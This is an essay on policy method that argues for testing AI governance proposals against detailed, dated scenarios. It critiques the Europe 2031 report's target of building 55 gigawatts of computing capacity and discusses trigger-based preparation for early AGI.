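The AI Futures Project recommends testing AI policies against detailed scenarios, a practice it calls "scenario scrutiny". Lifland told AXRP that working through events in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when a particular scenario is unlikely.

A dated story tests a proposal in more detail than a general scenario such as "progress accelerates". If the proposal is that American companies should pause once AI can automate AI research, the story's writer has to decide who detects the threshold, whether the companies share their evidence, how far behind the Chinese developers are and what the president does about it. The proposal may fail on any of these points, even if it sounds workable in the general scenario.

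In a discussion of the method, a member of the AI Futures Project suggested checking whether a plan works only if a major government or company acts strongly against its own incentives. This would count against the plan unless there is a good argument that the actor will behave that way. One reader objected that a scenario can also assume that someone has the authority to order and enforce a pause. If nobody has that authority, a policy's success in the scenario is little evidence that it would work.

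A scenario's low probability isn't a serious problem if the purpose is to find weaknesses in a policy. Designers find something to fix when their policy fails in a believable scenario. They learn much less if it succeeds, because the scenario is one of very many and its writer may have included an event that conveniently helps the policy.

The method is more dangerous when people use the story to choose a policy. *Europe 2031*, by a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, describes a Europe that falls behind in AI and by 2031 must become an American protectorate, turn to China or lose its influence. It recommends that Europe host 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031 and build it with American cloud companies in exchange for guaranteed access to leading models.

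Frederike, a critic of the proposal who shares its sense of urgency, objects that it vividly describes the consequences of inaction but omits those of acting on a scenario that proves false. Europe has about 2 gigawatts of the relevant capacity today, and the target is 55. Running continuously, 55 gigawatts would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Europe could also become more dependent on three American cloud providers.

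The 55-gigawatt figure is based on demand for this kind of computing growing tenfold in five years. If demand grew only fivefold, 15% of the world's capacity would be about 27 gigawatts, and Europe would have built twice what the target required. Much of the money spent on the excess would be hard to recover, because AI hardware loses value quickly.

*Europe 2031* examines the loss of access to foreign models, a danger that the compared scenario sets neglect. But its influence also shows how one story can produce agreement. According to Frederike, discussion among European decision-makers shifted within weeks from achieving independence to securing access to the leading models, whatever the trade-offs. Frederike also reports that after nearly every closed meeting on the subject, someone privately asked for help understanding the issue better. This is one critic's account, but if many participants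 had read the same scenario, their agreement was weak evidence that its recommendations were sound.

A fairer test would evaluate the recommendation in at least two futures, one in which the story's main premise is true and one in which it is false. Building 55 gigawatts might have low regret in the first and very high regret in the second, while the opposite might hold for building nothing. Officials could then look for a plan in between, such as securing sites and grid connections now and buying the chips only if demand grows as predicted.

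Sarma and colleagues describe the same conflict over preparing for early AGI. If AGI arrives soon and governments are unprepared, the damage could be severe and obvious. But hasty rules can burden small companies and prevent research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. An appeal to catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of spending. They recommend investing first in what is useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to evaluate AI systems, and tying other measures to observable triggers.

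One of their triggers is AI that autonomously completes software projects lasting several weeks. As written, it could leave officials arguing over whether it has been met just when they need to make a decision, because METR's tests and OpenAI's records of real research already show very different results. Officials who adopt such a trigger should therefore decide in advance which tasks count, how often AI must succeed and who will measure its performance.
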